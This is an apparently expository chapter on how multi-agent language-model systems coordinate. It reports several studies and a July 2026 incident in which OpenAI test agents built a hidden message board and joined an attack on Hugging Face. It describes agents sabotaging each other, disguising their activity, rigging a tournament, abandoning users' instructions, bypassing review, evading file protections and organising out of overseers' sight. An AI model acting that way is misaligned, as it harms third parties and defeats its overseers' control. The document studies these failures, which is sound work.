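Agents may agree on a single choice, such as a name or a date format, but most work also requires them to divide the task, share what they find and combine the results. A developer can arrange all of this in advance or leave part of it to the agents.

### The orchestrator

Most developers put an orchestrator in charge of the workers. It sends each one a prompt, reads the answers, and decides whether to accept them, ask again or stop, so the workers do not need to interact. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues note in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) that current systems rely heavily on central orchestration or on message formats fixed in advance.

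Coordinating agents through an orchestrator is popular partly because it requires little of the models. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a prompt going in and a result coming out, but have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with goals of their own. An orchestrator also lets the developer check results and stop the work in one place.

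Using a team does not reliably produce better work, however. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks. The study used up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools and total number of steps. In some teams an orchestrator directed the workers, in others the agents debated as peers, and in others they worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. The table compares the teams' average scores with a single agent's on four of the six sets.

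| Task | Orchestrator | Peers | Separate workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| **Web research** | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| **Office tasks** | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| **Planning in Minecraft** | −50% | −42% | −70% |

Teams did well in financial analysis because several agents could follow different lines of research at once, but in Minecraft each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. In a team, an orchestrator assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs didn't need separate workers. The team used much of its budget on messages. In general, adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

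Peers beat the orchestrator on three of these four sets. Kim and colleagues nevertheless argue that an orchestrator limits errors, because it checks the workers' results before combining them. They report that separate workers amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

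### A catalogue of failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks with the help of six expert annotators, and sorted the failures into 14 types. They then used a language model to classify failures in a larger collection of 1,642 runs. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks.

The failure types fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the first edition of the catalogue, in which 41.8% of failures came from how the developer specified the task and set up the system, 36.9% from misalignment between agents, and 21.3% from poor checking of the results. In the larger collection, repeating a finished step accounted for 15.7% of failures and disobeying the task description for 11.8%. Agents stepped outside their assigned roles in only 1.5% of cases.

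*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts the second group at 32.3% and breaks it down by type. Drifting off the task made up 7.4% and failing to ask for clarification 6.8%, compared with 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input and 0.8% for withholding information. The kind of withholding o3 showed in the information-sharing test therefore seems rare in ordinary teams. The paper presents these figures as results from its own runs, but its figures for the first group are identical to those of Cemri and colleagues, so the whole list probably comes from their catalogue.

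These percentages are shares of the failures found, not the chance that a run will fail in a particular way. Not all of the failures are failures of cooperation, since a single agent can also repeat itself or misread its instructions. The small percentages should be read with particular caution, because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models given the same outputs and definitions of failure could disagree about what had gone wrong.

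Still, the catalogue suggests that developers could prevent many failures by writing clearer instructions and checking results better. It does not show how much of the division of labour they should prescribe.

### Fixed order, free roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* addresses that question. In its centrally controlled teams, one agent assigned roles to the others, which then worked in parallel. In its fully autonomous teams, all agents chose their roles simultaneously, knowing only which roles the group had filled on earlier tasks, so several often did the same job. In the best arrangement, agents took turns in a fixed order. Each read the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or skipped the task.

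The fixed order's reported advantages of 44% over full autonomy and 14% over central control depend on how the study scored quality. A language model graded each result from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the study divided the total by 16. With sixteen Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, the fixed order scored 0.875 and central control 0.767, or 14 and about 12.3 points out of 16. The comparison with full autonomy used eight agents running the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini, and there the fixed order scored 11.6 points and full autonomy 8.

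The percentages are somewhat arbitrary because the lowest possible total is 4 points. If the scale started at zero, the 14% would become 21% and the 44% would become 87%. The gains in points are more informative. The fixed order gained less than 2 points out of 16 over central control and about 3.5 over full autonomy.

The grader was a different model from the agents, which reduces the risk that it favoured its own style. But no human graded a sample for comparison, and the study acknowledges that such graders may prefer longer answers. All the tasks were synthetic, and without a single-agent baseline the study cannot show that they needed a team. The 14% advantage rests on only 120 tasks per model, though the advantage was also about 12% with each of two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

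It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from letting agents choose their roles. Agents in the fixed order could read each other's finished work, while those under central control worked in parallel and could not. A separate test with eight agents compared free and assigned roles and found much smaller effects. Free roles raised Claude's score by 3.5% and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. GLM-5 did better in the fixed order even though free roles seemed to hurt it, so seeing the earlier work probably mattered more than choosing a role.

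Taking turns is slow, because the last of sixteen agents has to wait for fifteen others. Adding agents does not necessarily improve quality. In another part of the study, quality on simple tasks was about the same with 256 agents as with 64, and about 45% of the 256 did not take part.

### A swarm looking for vulnerabilities

A shared forum lets agents in a swarm see each other's work without taking turns. Anthropic gave 45 agents access to a forum and a virtual machine each, and used the same prompt to ask them all to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each with its own part of the code to search.

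With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities, almost thirteen times as many as the 21 found by the independent agents. The swarm also used more tokens, the fragments of words that language models process: 27 million, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. Per million tokens, the swarm found about three times as many vulnerabilities, about 9.9 compared with 3.2.

The two methods also searched different places. Anthropic told the independent agents to look only in each project's core directories, but roughly half of the swarm's findings were outside them. The swarm's findings inside the core directories come to about 4.9 per million tokens, which understates its rate there because the token count includes work elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable within the core directories. The swarm may have a modest advantage, but one total for each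 method is too little evidence to establish it.

The swarm and the independent agents found only 12 vulnerabilities in common, and the independent agents found 9 that the swarm missed. A developer with a large enough budget might do best to run both.

The swarm's agents could search wherever they expected to find the most vulnerabilities, which may explain their larger total better than the forum does. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have had to give independent agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens. The swarm's agents organised some of the work themselves by building tools and specialising in particular kinds of vulnerability, but Anthropic designed the peer review and the final check. The choice of model also mattered, since a swarm of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 vulnerabilities.

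### Building one product

When a team of agents looks for vulnerabilities, an agent that misses one does not spoil the others' work. In another experiment, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, using a forum and a shared code repository. One prompt only told them to form teams. A second prescribed the types of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

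The prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast or too slow for a human player. The experiment therefore provides limited evidence about structure, because a hierarchy may only help once the agents can do the underlying work well.

The choice of model mattered much more to how the agents worked together. Anthropic measured how many proposed changes the agents merged into the main version of the game, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. Swarms of 80 agents proposed 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their changes and shared a substantial amount of code.

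Neither measure shows whether the code was good, and these teams merged everything but still built bad games. The results show that agents can avoid conflict by hardly working together, so a low number of conflicts is weak evidence of cooperation.

### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of a model tend to make the same choices. This may have helped the sellers in Anthropic's pricing test to match prices, but it makes it harder for copies to divide work. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a swarm to have each agent build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have consulted each other on the forum.

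The same tendency can overload a shared resource when each agent needs the others to do something different. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. To get its own jobs through, each agent sent repeated requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) studied coordination with a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know the group's size or see each other's guesses. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

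Suppose the target is 63. If all ten agents say 6, the total is 60, which is too low. If they all then say 7, the total is 70, which is too high. Agents that always give the same number as each other can switch between 6 and 7 forever. To reach 63, some have to respond differently from others, for example with three saying 7 and seven saying 6.

Riedl measured synergy to test whether such groups behave as more than a collection of individuals. Synergy is information that several agents' actions carry together but none carries alone. For example, two agents might each guess high or low at random, in a group that hits its target when their guesses differ and misses when they match. Someone who knows both guesses can predict the result perfectly, but knowing only one doesn't help.

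Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The first used plain instructions. The second gave every agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. He found signs of synergy in all three. Personas gave the agents more stable differences in how they guessed, and the added instruction strengthened these differences. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. He interprets this as a change from loosely connected individuals to a group working towards a common goal.

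The instruction changed how the agents coordinated, but the success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions. Riedl found some evidence of an indirect benefit through synergy, although it fell just short of statistical significance. Synergy alone did not predict success, but it helped when the agents' guesses also carried overlapping information, which he takes as a sign that the agents were pursuing the same goal.

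The evidence for synergy is also weaker than it looks. On one of his main tests, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The result became highly significant only when he combined all the groups, although a second test supported it. Thinking about others can also backfire. Agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck deliberating endlessly about how to reconcile their own strategy with the group's ambiguous feedback.

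### Putting knowledge together

Agents with different information face almost the opposite problem, because they first have to make sure they mean the same thing. Davidson and colleagues tested this with six-by-six grid mazes. Each of two agents received a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could communicate in any way. To separate skill at mazes from skill at teamwork, the researchers also gave single agents either the full map or both partial maps.

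They scored each attempt by how much of the route it completed. A pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route got (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75. Nearly all of the 32 models they tested did significantly worse working with a copy of themselves than alone. The drop was especially large for some small models trained to imitate larger ones.

Many failures began with notation. In one conversation, two Grok 3 agents could each read a map but had no shared convention for describing it. The first gave a cell's row and then its column, without saying so, and the second read the numbers as column and then row. The start and goal lay on the diagonal, where both readings give the same cell, so the agents did not notice the mismatch at first.

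Speaking order mattered for the same reason. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. As the first speaker, o3 defined a coordinate system, stated where the maze started and asked for the missing cells. When it spoke second, it partly imitated GPT-4.1-mini's vaguer style.

Davidson and colleagues turned this into a remedy they call relay inference, in which a strong model writes the opening message and a weaker, cheaper one takes over. One message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker models. The message could not have contained the solution, because o3 had seen only half the map. Bringing o3 in after two weak models had been talking for a while helped less. The strong model in effect sets a convention for the pair, much as a designer could in the prompt.

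These models date from 2025, but some newer ones still have the problem. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, used a stricter version of the task in which every move had to be correct. GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the full map, but two copies with partial maps solved almost none when they passed each other their full responses.

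Shi and colleagues then replaced free conversation with short messages that contained either a proposed move or a probability for each possible move. Probabilities should be more useful because they show how sure the sender is. Suppose one agent thinks the next move is right, and its partner has separate evidence that down is 80% likely to be correct. If these are the only two moves and neither is favoured in advance, the pair should go down if the first agent is 51% sure, but right if it is 99% sure. An agent that could send only a proposed move would send "right" in both cases.

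For three of the four models tested, sharing stated probabilities worked no better than sharing proposed moves. The models' stated confidence often did not match their accuracy. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a small program on 100 mazes to correct each message before passing it on. This at least doubled the success rate of the probability messages after four rounds.

Much of that gain may have little to do with teamwork. Because the route always ran from the top left to the bottom right, the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the trained program. This rule mostly supplied knowledge about the mazes. GPT-5 did slightly better with the program than with the rule, so some models can use more precise probabilities.

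Agents can fail to pool their information even when they understand each other's messages. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or investment. The facts given to all four favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. If the facts fit into one agent's context, giving them all to that agent is therefore safer than relying on a discussion.

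### Incompatible instructions

The agents in all of these experiments had the same goal. Anthropic also tested agents with different goals. It asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

Every model soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents undid each other's work, interfered with each other's access and disguised their own activity. Anthropic classified how each conflict ended. In a settlement by force, one agent locked out the others. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all of them agreed to stop or resolved the conflict another way.

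Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. The 98% figure covers only how the conflicts ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force and later reversed its actions, by which time the damage to a real server might have been serious.

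Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament, in which the programming language that produced the fastest program won. This resembles the contracts between self-interested agents described earlier, except that these agents invented the procedure themselves. The tournament was not entirely fair, because one agent, in its private reasoning, looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions under an agreement the users had never approved.

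A truce ended the fighting, but it could not settle which language the program should be in, because only the people who gave the instructions could decide that. An orchestrator could have prevented the conflict by giving all three agents the same target, if those people had agreed on one.

### What agents cannot settle alone

Agents need the least help with decisions that each can make alone after seeing what the others have done. They chose roles, sat out tasks, built tools and specialised without detailed instructions. A designer can support this by letting agents see each other's finished work, but may gain little by writing job descriptions, at least with capable models.

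Some choices, such as a coordinate system or the goal of a shared project, work only if the other agents accept them, so one agent cannot make them alone. The designer should make these choices, or let a strong agent announce the notation at the start. Copies of one model also need something to set them apart, such as separate areas to search or a fixed order of work. Someone has to check the result, because a group can agree on an answer that contradicts facts known only to individual members.

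How much help a team needs depends on the model. Sonnet 5 shared code where older models had worked separately, and Mythos 5 nearly always made peace in the end. These changes came with new models, while changing the game's prompts had little effect. A developer who replaces the model therefore needs to test the team again.

Whether a team helps also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues built a statistical model to predict the best arrangement of agents from features such as the number of tools and a single agent's score. The model explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. For tasks like the Minecraft wall, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent did best.

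## Unrequested favours between agents with separate tasks

Agents that share a workspace may help each other even if nobody has made them a team. This help usually gets somebody's work done, so it looks harmless. *The Helpful Agent Problem* tests how it affects teams outside the exchange.

### The shared workspace

In the study's example, Alice needs a change to a settings file that Bob owns. The system lets agents edit only their own files, so Alice has to send the change to a reviewer, who can edit any file and approves only harmless changes. When the reviewer is unavailable, Alice can't proceed. Bob can edit the file, so he makes the change for her. Alice finishes her task, but the change breaks a service that belongs to Dave, who wasn't involved.

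Each agent has its own task and reward, and neither gains when the other succeeds. An agent's task scope is the set of files its current task requires it to change. A favour is an unreviewed edit outside the helper's task scope that another agent's task needs. It is harmful if it leaves anyone other than the agent it was meant to help worse off. Bob owns the file he edits, so he breaks no access rule, but he bypasses the review. By the definitions used here, this cooperation is emergent, and a harmful favour is also collusion, even if neither agent intends harm.

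Harm is often avoidable. In one test task, an agent needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but the other agent's file limits every service to 100. The agent could raise the shared limit, but that would change how every other service behaves. Adding a separate limit for the one service that needs it works just as well without affecting the others.

The main test, FavorBench, uses ten small artificial code repositories. In each run, two copies of one model work through 12 rounds of separate tasks. A reviewer answers requests in the first two rounds, then stops responding. Five of the remaining ten rounds are traps, where the obvious change breaks an absent team's service but a safe alternative exists. In the other five, no absent team depends on the changed file. The agent that needs the change can almost never finish its task without it. Agents earn points only for their own tasks, and the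 tests they can run still pass after a harmful change. A favour counted as harmful if an absent team's tests failed and undoing the favour fixed them.

A second test adapts *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026), a benchmark in which pairs of agents add overlapping features to real open-source software. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 25% of cases, about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. The adapted version gives Bob a file that Alice's feature depends on and lets him approve her change with a single command. It has no absent team, so it measures favours but not harm.

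### Favours and harm by model

Agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of FavorBench runs and 95% of the adapted CooperBench runs. When counted by task rather than by run, the rates were 46.9% and 69.8%. On FavorBench's trap tasks, 43.7% of completed favours harmed an absent team.

The table gives percentages for each model. Where a cell has two figures, the first comes from runs with harmless tasks in the first two rounds, and the second from runs that began with traps so that the agents could see the reviewer reject harmful changes. A favour counts as volunteered if the helper acted on a request or need that the other agent had not directly addressed to it.

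| Model | FavorBench tasks with a favour | Volunteered | Harmful, on traps | CooperBench tasks with a favour | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 70 / 67 | 45 / 62 | 50 / 25 | 56 | 21 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | 60 / 42 | 89 / 81 | 70 / 52 | 47 | 19 |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | 43 / 34 | 28 / 25 | 75 / 43 | 88 | 22 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 29 / 29 | 22 / 26 | 0 / 1 | 89 | 6 |

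Overall, agents volunteered 52% of the favours in FavorBench and 16% in CooperBench. They did no favours without first seeing a request or a stated need. DeepSeek agents asked the file's owner directly in fewer than 10% of FavorBench tasks, but the owner often picked up requests meant for the reviewer. Explicit refusals were rare with every model. Owners that did not help usually did nothing or endorsed the change without making it.

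Claude's favours in FavorBench were almost always safe, so helping does not have to cause harm. For the other three models, seeing the reviewer reject harmful changes reduced the harmful share of favours by a quarter to a half. The 43.7% harmful share applies only to traps, which made up half the tasks. If favours were equally common on both kinds of task, about 22% of all favours did harm. The absent teams had nothing to gain because their services already worked, so FavorBench cannot show whether favours ever benefit outsiders.

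The high rates in CooperBench may partly reflect a misunderstanding. The file that assigns ownership is called CODEOWNERS, and on GitHub such a file usually lists the people who should review a change. A model trained on real projects might reasonably have treated the owner's approval as the proper review.

### Why the agents helped

Reciprocity can't explain these favours well. Throughout a run, only one agent needs the other's files, so it can't return a favour of this kind. The instructions don't mention this, so a helper might have hoped for repayment at first, but it should then have helped less often as none came. In 20 runs with GPT-6 Luna, the rate of favours instead rose from 65% in the first round without a reviewer to between 85% and 95% from the fourth such round on. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026) also found that protocol violations can emerge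 through repeated interaction, even when nobody explicitly tells the agents to misbehave.

When experimenters removed the interaction history from earlier tasks in CooperBench, GPT-6 Luna still did favours in 61% of tasks, DeepSeek in 45% and Gemini in 71%. Restoring the history clearly raised the rate only for Gemini.

The prospect of earning points does not explain the favours either. In one experiment with only trap tasks, both agents lost 10 points for each failed test that belonged to an absent team, so a favour could lose the helper points but never earn any. GPT-6 Luna still did favours in 71% of tasks, compared with 78% without the penalty.

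This suggests that the models help by default when they see a request they can fulfil. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar default in a different game. Six players each start with 40 units and can contribute up to 4 units per round to a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund ends below 120 units, the players risk losing whatever they have kept. When the risk was zero, contributing could only reduce a player's own payoff, but four of the five models still contributed. Several models could identify which strategy had the higher payoff at a given risk, yet this hardly affected their contributions. Most models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own payoff mattered, so instructions can weaken the default.

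Agents also do fewer unrequested favours when they are short of time. GPT-6 Luna did favours in 86% of tasks when the owner had 15 turns, 43% with 8 turns and none with 4. An explicit instruction to help raised the rate at 4 turns to 87%, so the owner could have helped within 4 turns but put its own task first.

Not all models share this default. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, GPT-5-mini answered only 45% of requests for information, although sharing had no downside for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent more information than other agents had asked for. The evidence suggests that the default is common in recent models, but it does not show which part of their training produces it.

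### Guarantees on paper

The strictest remedy in *The Helpful Agent Problem* is a social law that allows agents to edit only files within their current task scope. This rules out favours by definition. It also rules out harm, assuming that changes the reviewer approves and edits owners make within their own scope are harmless, because only owners' edits outside their scope could then do harm, and the law forbids those.

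The assumption about owners' own edits is the weaker one, because Bob could break Dave's service while doing his own task and the law would not forbid it. Defining scope by whole files also leaves a gap, because if Bob's task requires a change to the same settings file, he can add Alice's change without leaving his scope.

A more permissive law would let safe favours continue by allowing an edit outside an agent's scope if a safety check certified it. If the check never certifies a harmful edit, and the same two assumptions hold, no permitted edit can harm anyone except possibly the agent it was meant to help. But the check would have to account for everyone who depends on the file, and according to the study, a real system may lack that information. The experimenters did not test this law.

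### What changed behaviour

The experimenters tested the task-scope law only as an instruction in the prompt and only on GPT-6 Luna. The table compares it with other remedies, and each percentage is from 20 runs. The first four rows come from runs with the usual mixture of tasks, and the last four come from runs with only traps.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful favours, on traps | Requester's success |
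|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed tasks, no remedy** | 86 | 45 | 86 |
| **Ask only the reviewer** | 61 | 44 | 61 |
| **Edit only for your own task** | 0 | – | 0 |
| **No shared channel** | 20 | 33 | 20 |
| **Only traps, no remedy** | 78 | 44 | 78 |
| **Penalty for harm** | 71 | 24 | 71 |
| **Feedback naming the files** | 83 | 26 | 83 |
| **Feedback naming the exact change** | 87 | 21 | 84 |

Telling agents to ask only the reviewer stopped all direct requests to owners. But owners still saw requests to the reviewer in the shared channel and acted on them, so every remaining favour was volunteered. Replacing the channel with private messages ended volunteering, though agents could still ask each other directly.

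Telling agents to edit only what their own task needed eliminated favours. The standard instructions told agents to send changes to other agents' files to the reviewer, but didn't say whether owners could edit their own files for another agent. The new instruction ruled this out, but it also left the requester unable to finish any task, because the reviewer was silent. In a smaller test of ten runs, keeping the reviewer available throughout also eliminated favours, and it raised the requester's success rate from 54% to 93%. A task-scope rule therefore works best when the reviewer reliably answers.

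Penalties and feedback made favours safer without stopping them. Before each new task, agents received feedback describing what their previous task had broken. One message traced a failure to the word "chat", which an agent had inserted at the start of a shared list instead of the end. Per 100 trap tasks, agents did about 34 harmful favours with no remedy, 17 with the penalty and 18 with the most precise feedback. That feedback prevented nearly as much harm as the penalty, and the requester completed 84% of its tasks with the feedback compared with 71% under the penalty. The penalty may have worked partly by informing agents, who learned after each task how many of the absent teams' tests had failed.

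None of these results is a guarantee, including the zero for the task-scope instruction. Studies of agents working alone show that written limits usually help but can fail. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. The statement reduced the share of runs with unauthorised actions from 17% to zero with one model, and from 21% and 16% to 4% with two others. The surrounding software had a larger effect. Across 500 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 28% of runs in Claude Code with the permission gate disabled, and in 1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before it continues.

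*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested an explicit rule against changing protected files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed it in every case, but Kimi K3 got around the protection in 13 of 100 cases. A developer who needs agents to stay within their tasks should therefore have software block the edits.

### Limits of artificial workspaces

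All the evidence of harm comes from FavorBench's artificial repositories, because the CooperBench version had no absent team. The experimenters decided how often traps appeared and how long the reviewer stayed silent. In a real company, the requester might wait a day or find another reviewer. Both agents always ran on the same model, so the experiments did not test how readily agents help one that runs on a different model.

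Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Lim and Neo had a judge compare coding sessions with real ones and choose the more realistic. The judge chose sessions a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time, sessions that continued a real one 42% of the time, and entirely real sessions 43% of the time. FavorBench contains working code and no benchmark terminology, so it may be more convincing than invented sessions.

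The favour rate is sensitive to small details. In 20 runs with GPT-6 Luna, it was 65% when agents saw the last line of each failed test's output and 86% when they saw the line that named the error. The share of favours that did harm was 45% in both cases. For these tasks, that share may therefore be a steadier measure than the favour rate.

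## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

FavorBench tested favours between two agents in a small artificial workspace. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated for days through a message board they had improvised, although OpenAI had meant each one to work alone. On 11 July, hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and gained access to some of its internal systems.

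Most of what outsiders know about how the agents organised comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August.

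### Stuck agents and a shared service

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a program. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of them in parallel on 7 July. Some of the tasks, roughly 30–40% by the estimate of ExploitGym's makers, are unintentionally impossible because the flaw can't be exploited. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

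Many of the agents also had budgets that let them run for days, and OpenAI found that those that reasoned most were the most likely to end up on the board. All the agents installed software from the same internal service, where they could see traces of each other's activity and leave text for others to read.

On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a short request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours there were 76 agents and 1,953 messages, so growth had slowed. It picked up again when OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

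The board didn't depend on one inventive agent. Other agents had opened a less popular board about five hours earlier. Agents had also been leaving each other notes in the same way since May, when one asked during training whether anyone had a file it needed. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says an internal team saw some of this activity in late May. OpenAI cleared the earlier messages when it rebuilt the service in early July, but the leaders handling the repair did not know how significant the messages were. The agents had a new board within two days of the tests restarting.

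### Names, mailboxes and vetoes

OpenAI's agents had to work out how to use their message board, whereas Anthropic gave its swarms a forum. The OpenAI agents chose names, often based on their tasks, and usually kept them. They labelled messages as questions, answers, ideas or urgent alerts, and often said who a message was for and where to reply. Excluding files, about half of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify shared information or ideas, and a quarter asked for something.

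Some conventions took several attempts to catch on. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox because the main list had become too long to read comfortably, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. Within minutes it tried to reply to a colleague's mailbox, but the colleague didn't have one. The two were using mailboxes by the next day, and others began to copy them. One agent inspected a new mailbox seven minutes after it was created and made its own, which eventually collected 124 entries. In all, agents posted about 19,500 messages to mailboxes.

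This resembles Shoham and Tennenholtz's widget example, because no designer could have announced a convention for a board that was not supposed to exist. It also shows that copies of one model do not automatically share a convention, even when several of them think of it.

Agents used other signals to avoid interfering with each other. An agent could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case a file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write there. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

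These signals were social laws that the software did not enforce, so they worked only when agents took them seriously. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none arrived. A second complained that another agent had ignored repeated requests to pause and was blocking its work.

On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. In response, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Signatures make agreement easier in the Byzantine generals problem, but here they proved only that a message came from whoever had first published the key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

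### A coordinator and its recruiters

About ten hours after an agent posted the first request, a new agent arrived with the same task but a much larger budget. The older agent shared its notes with the newcomer, which became the board's most prominent early coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, many of which passed parts of the work on to others.

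Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were leading the attack. These figures are uncertain because they combine two ways of deciding what counts as an assignment. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced to this coordinator.

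The arrangement closely resembled Contract Net, in which a contractor can also become a manager. But nobody had appointed this coordinator or given it any power over the other agents, which could ignore its assignments. It had a large budget, its predecessor's notes and a plan, and these seem to have been enough for it to coordinate them.

The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and asked them to run experiments that could end their own runs or make them fail their tasks. The results would go to the rest of the group.

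Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They cannot say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents did not find the general solution they were looking for during the period studied.

### Risking one's own task

Many agents accepted the recruiters' requests, and some volunteered without being asked. Early on, one agent's run ended right after a risky test, and other agents warned on the board against repeating it.

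Another agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. A recruiter replied that the agent's score was already lost, whereas the result could "save hundreds". The agent wrote in its private reasoning that its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness" were in favour. It apparently went ahead with the experiment.

The sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds, because many volunteers, like this one, believed they would fail anyway. When agents expect to fail, even slight concern for others can produce what looks like great selflessness. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by 1 percentage point for each of 300 other agents, or 3 extra passes on average. An agent that cares about another's pass only 1% as much as its own would value those 3 passes at 0.03 of its own pass, so it would volunteer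 if its own chance of passing were below 3%.

Agents that still had something to lose were sometimes more careful. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment withdrew because it decided that the risk to its own score outweighed the benefit to the others. But recruiters persuaded another agent to go ahead, even though it had a very large budget left and had worried about forfeiting its chance.

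The agents' cooperation harmed Hugging Face and OpenAI. The agents had misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them, and according to OpenAI, their work did not improve their scores.

### Joining and refusing

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. This rate can't be assumed to hold for all the agents OpenAI launched, because the 1,200 on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands in the tests and disproportionately had hopeless tasks and large budgets.

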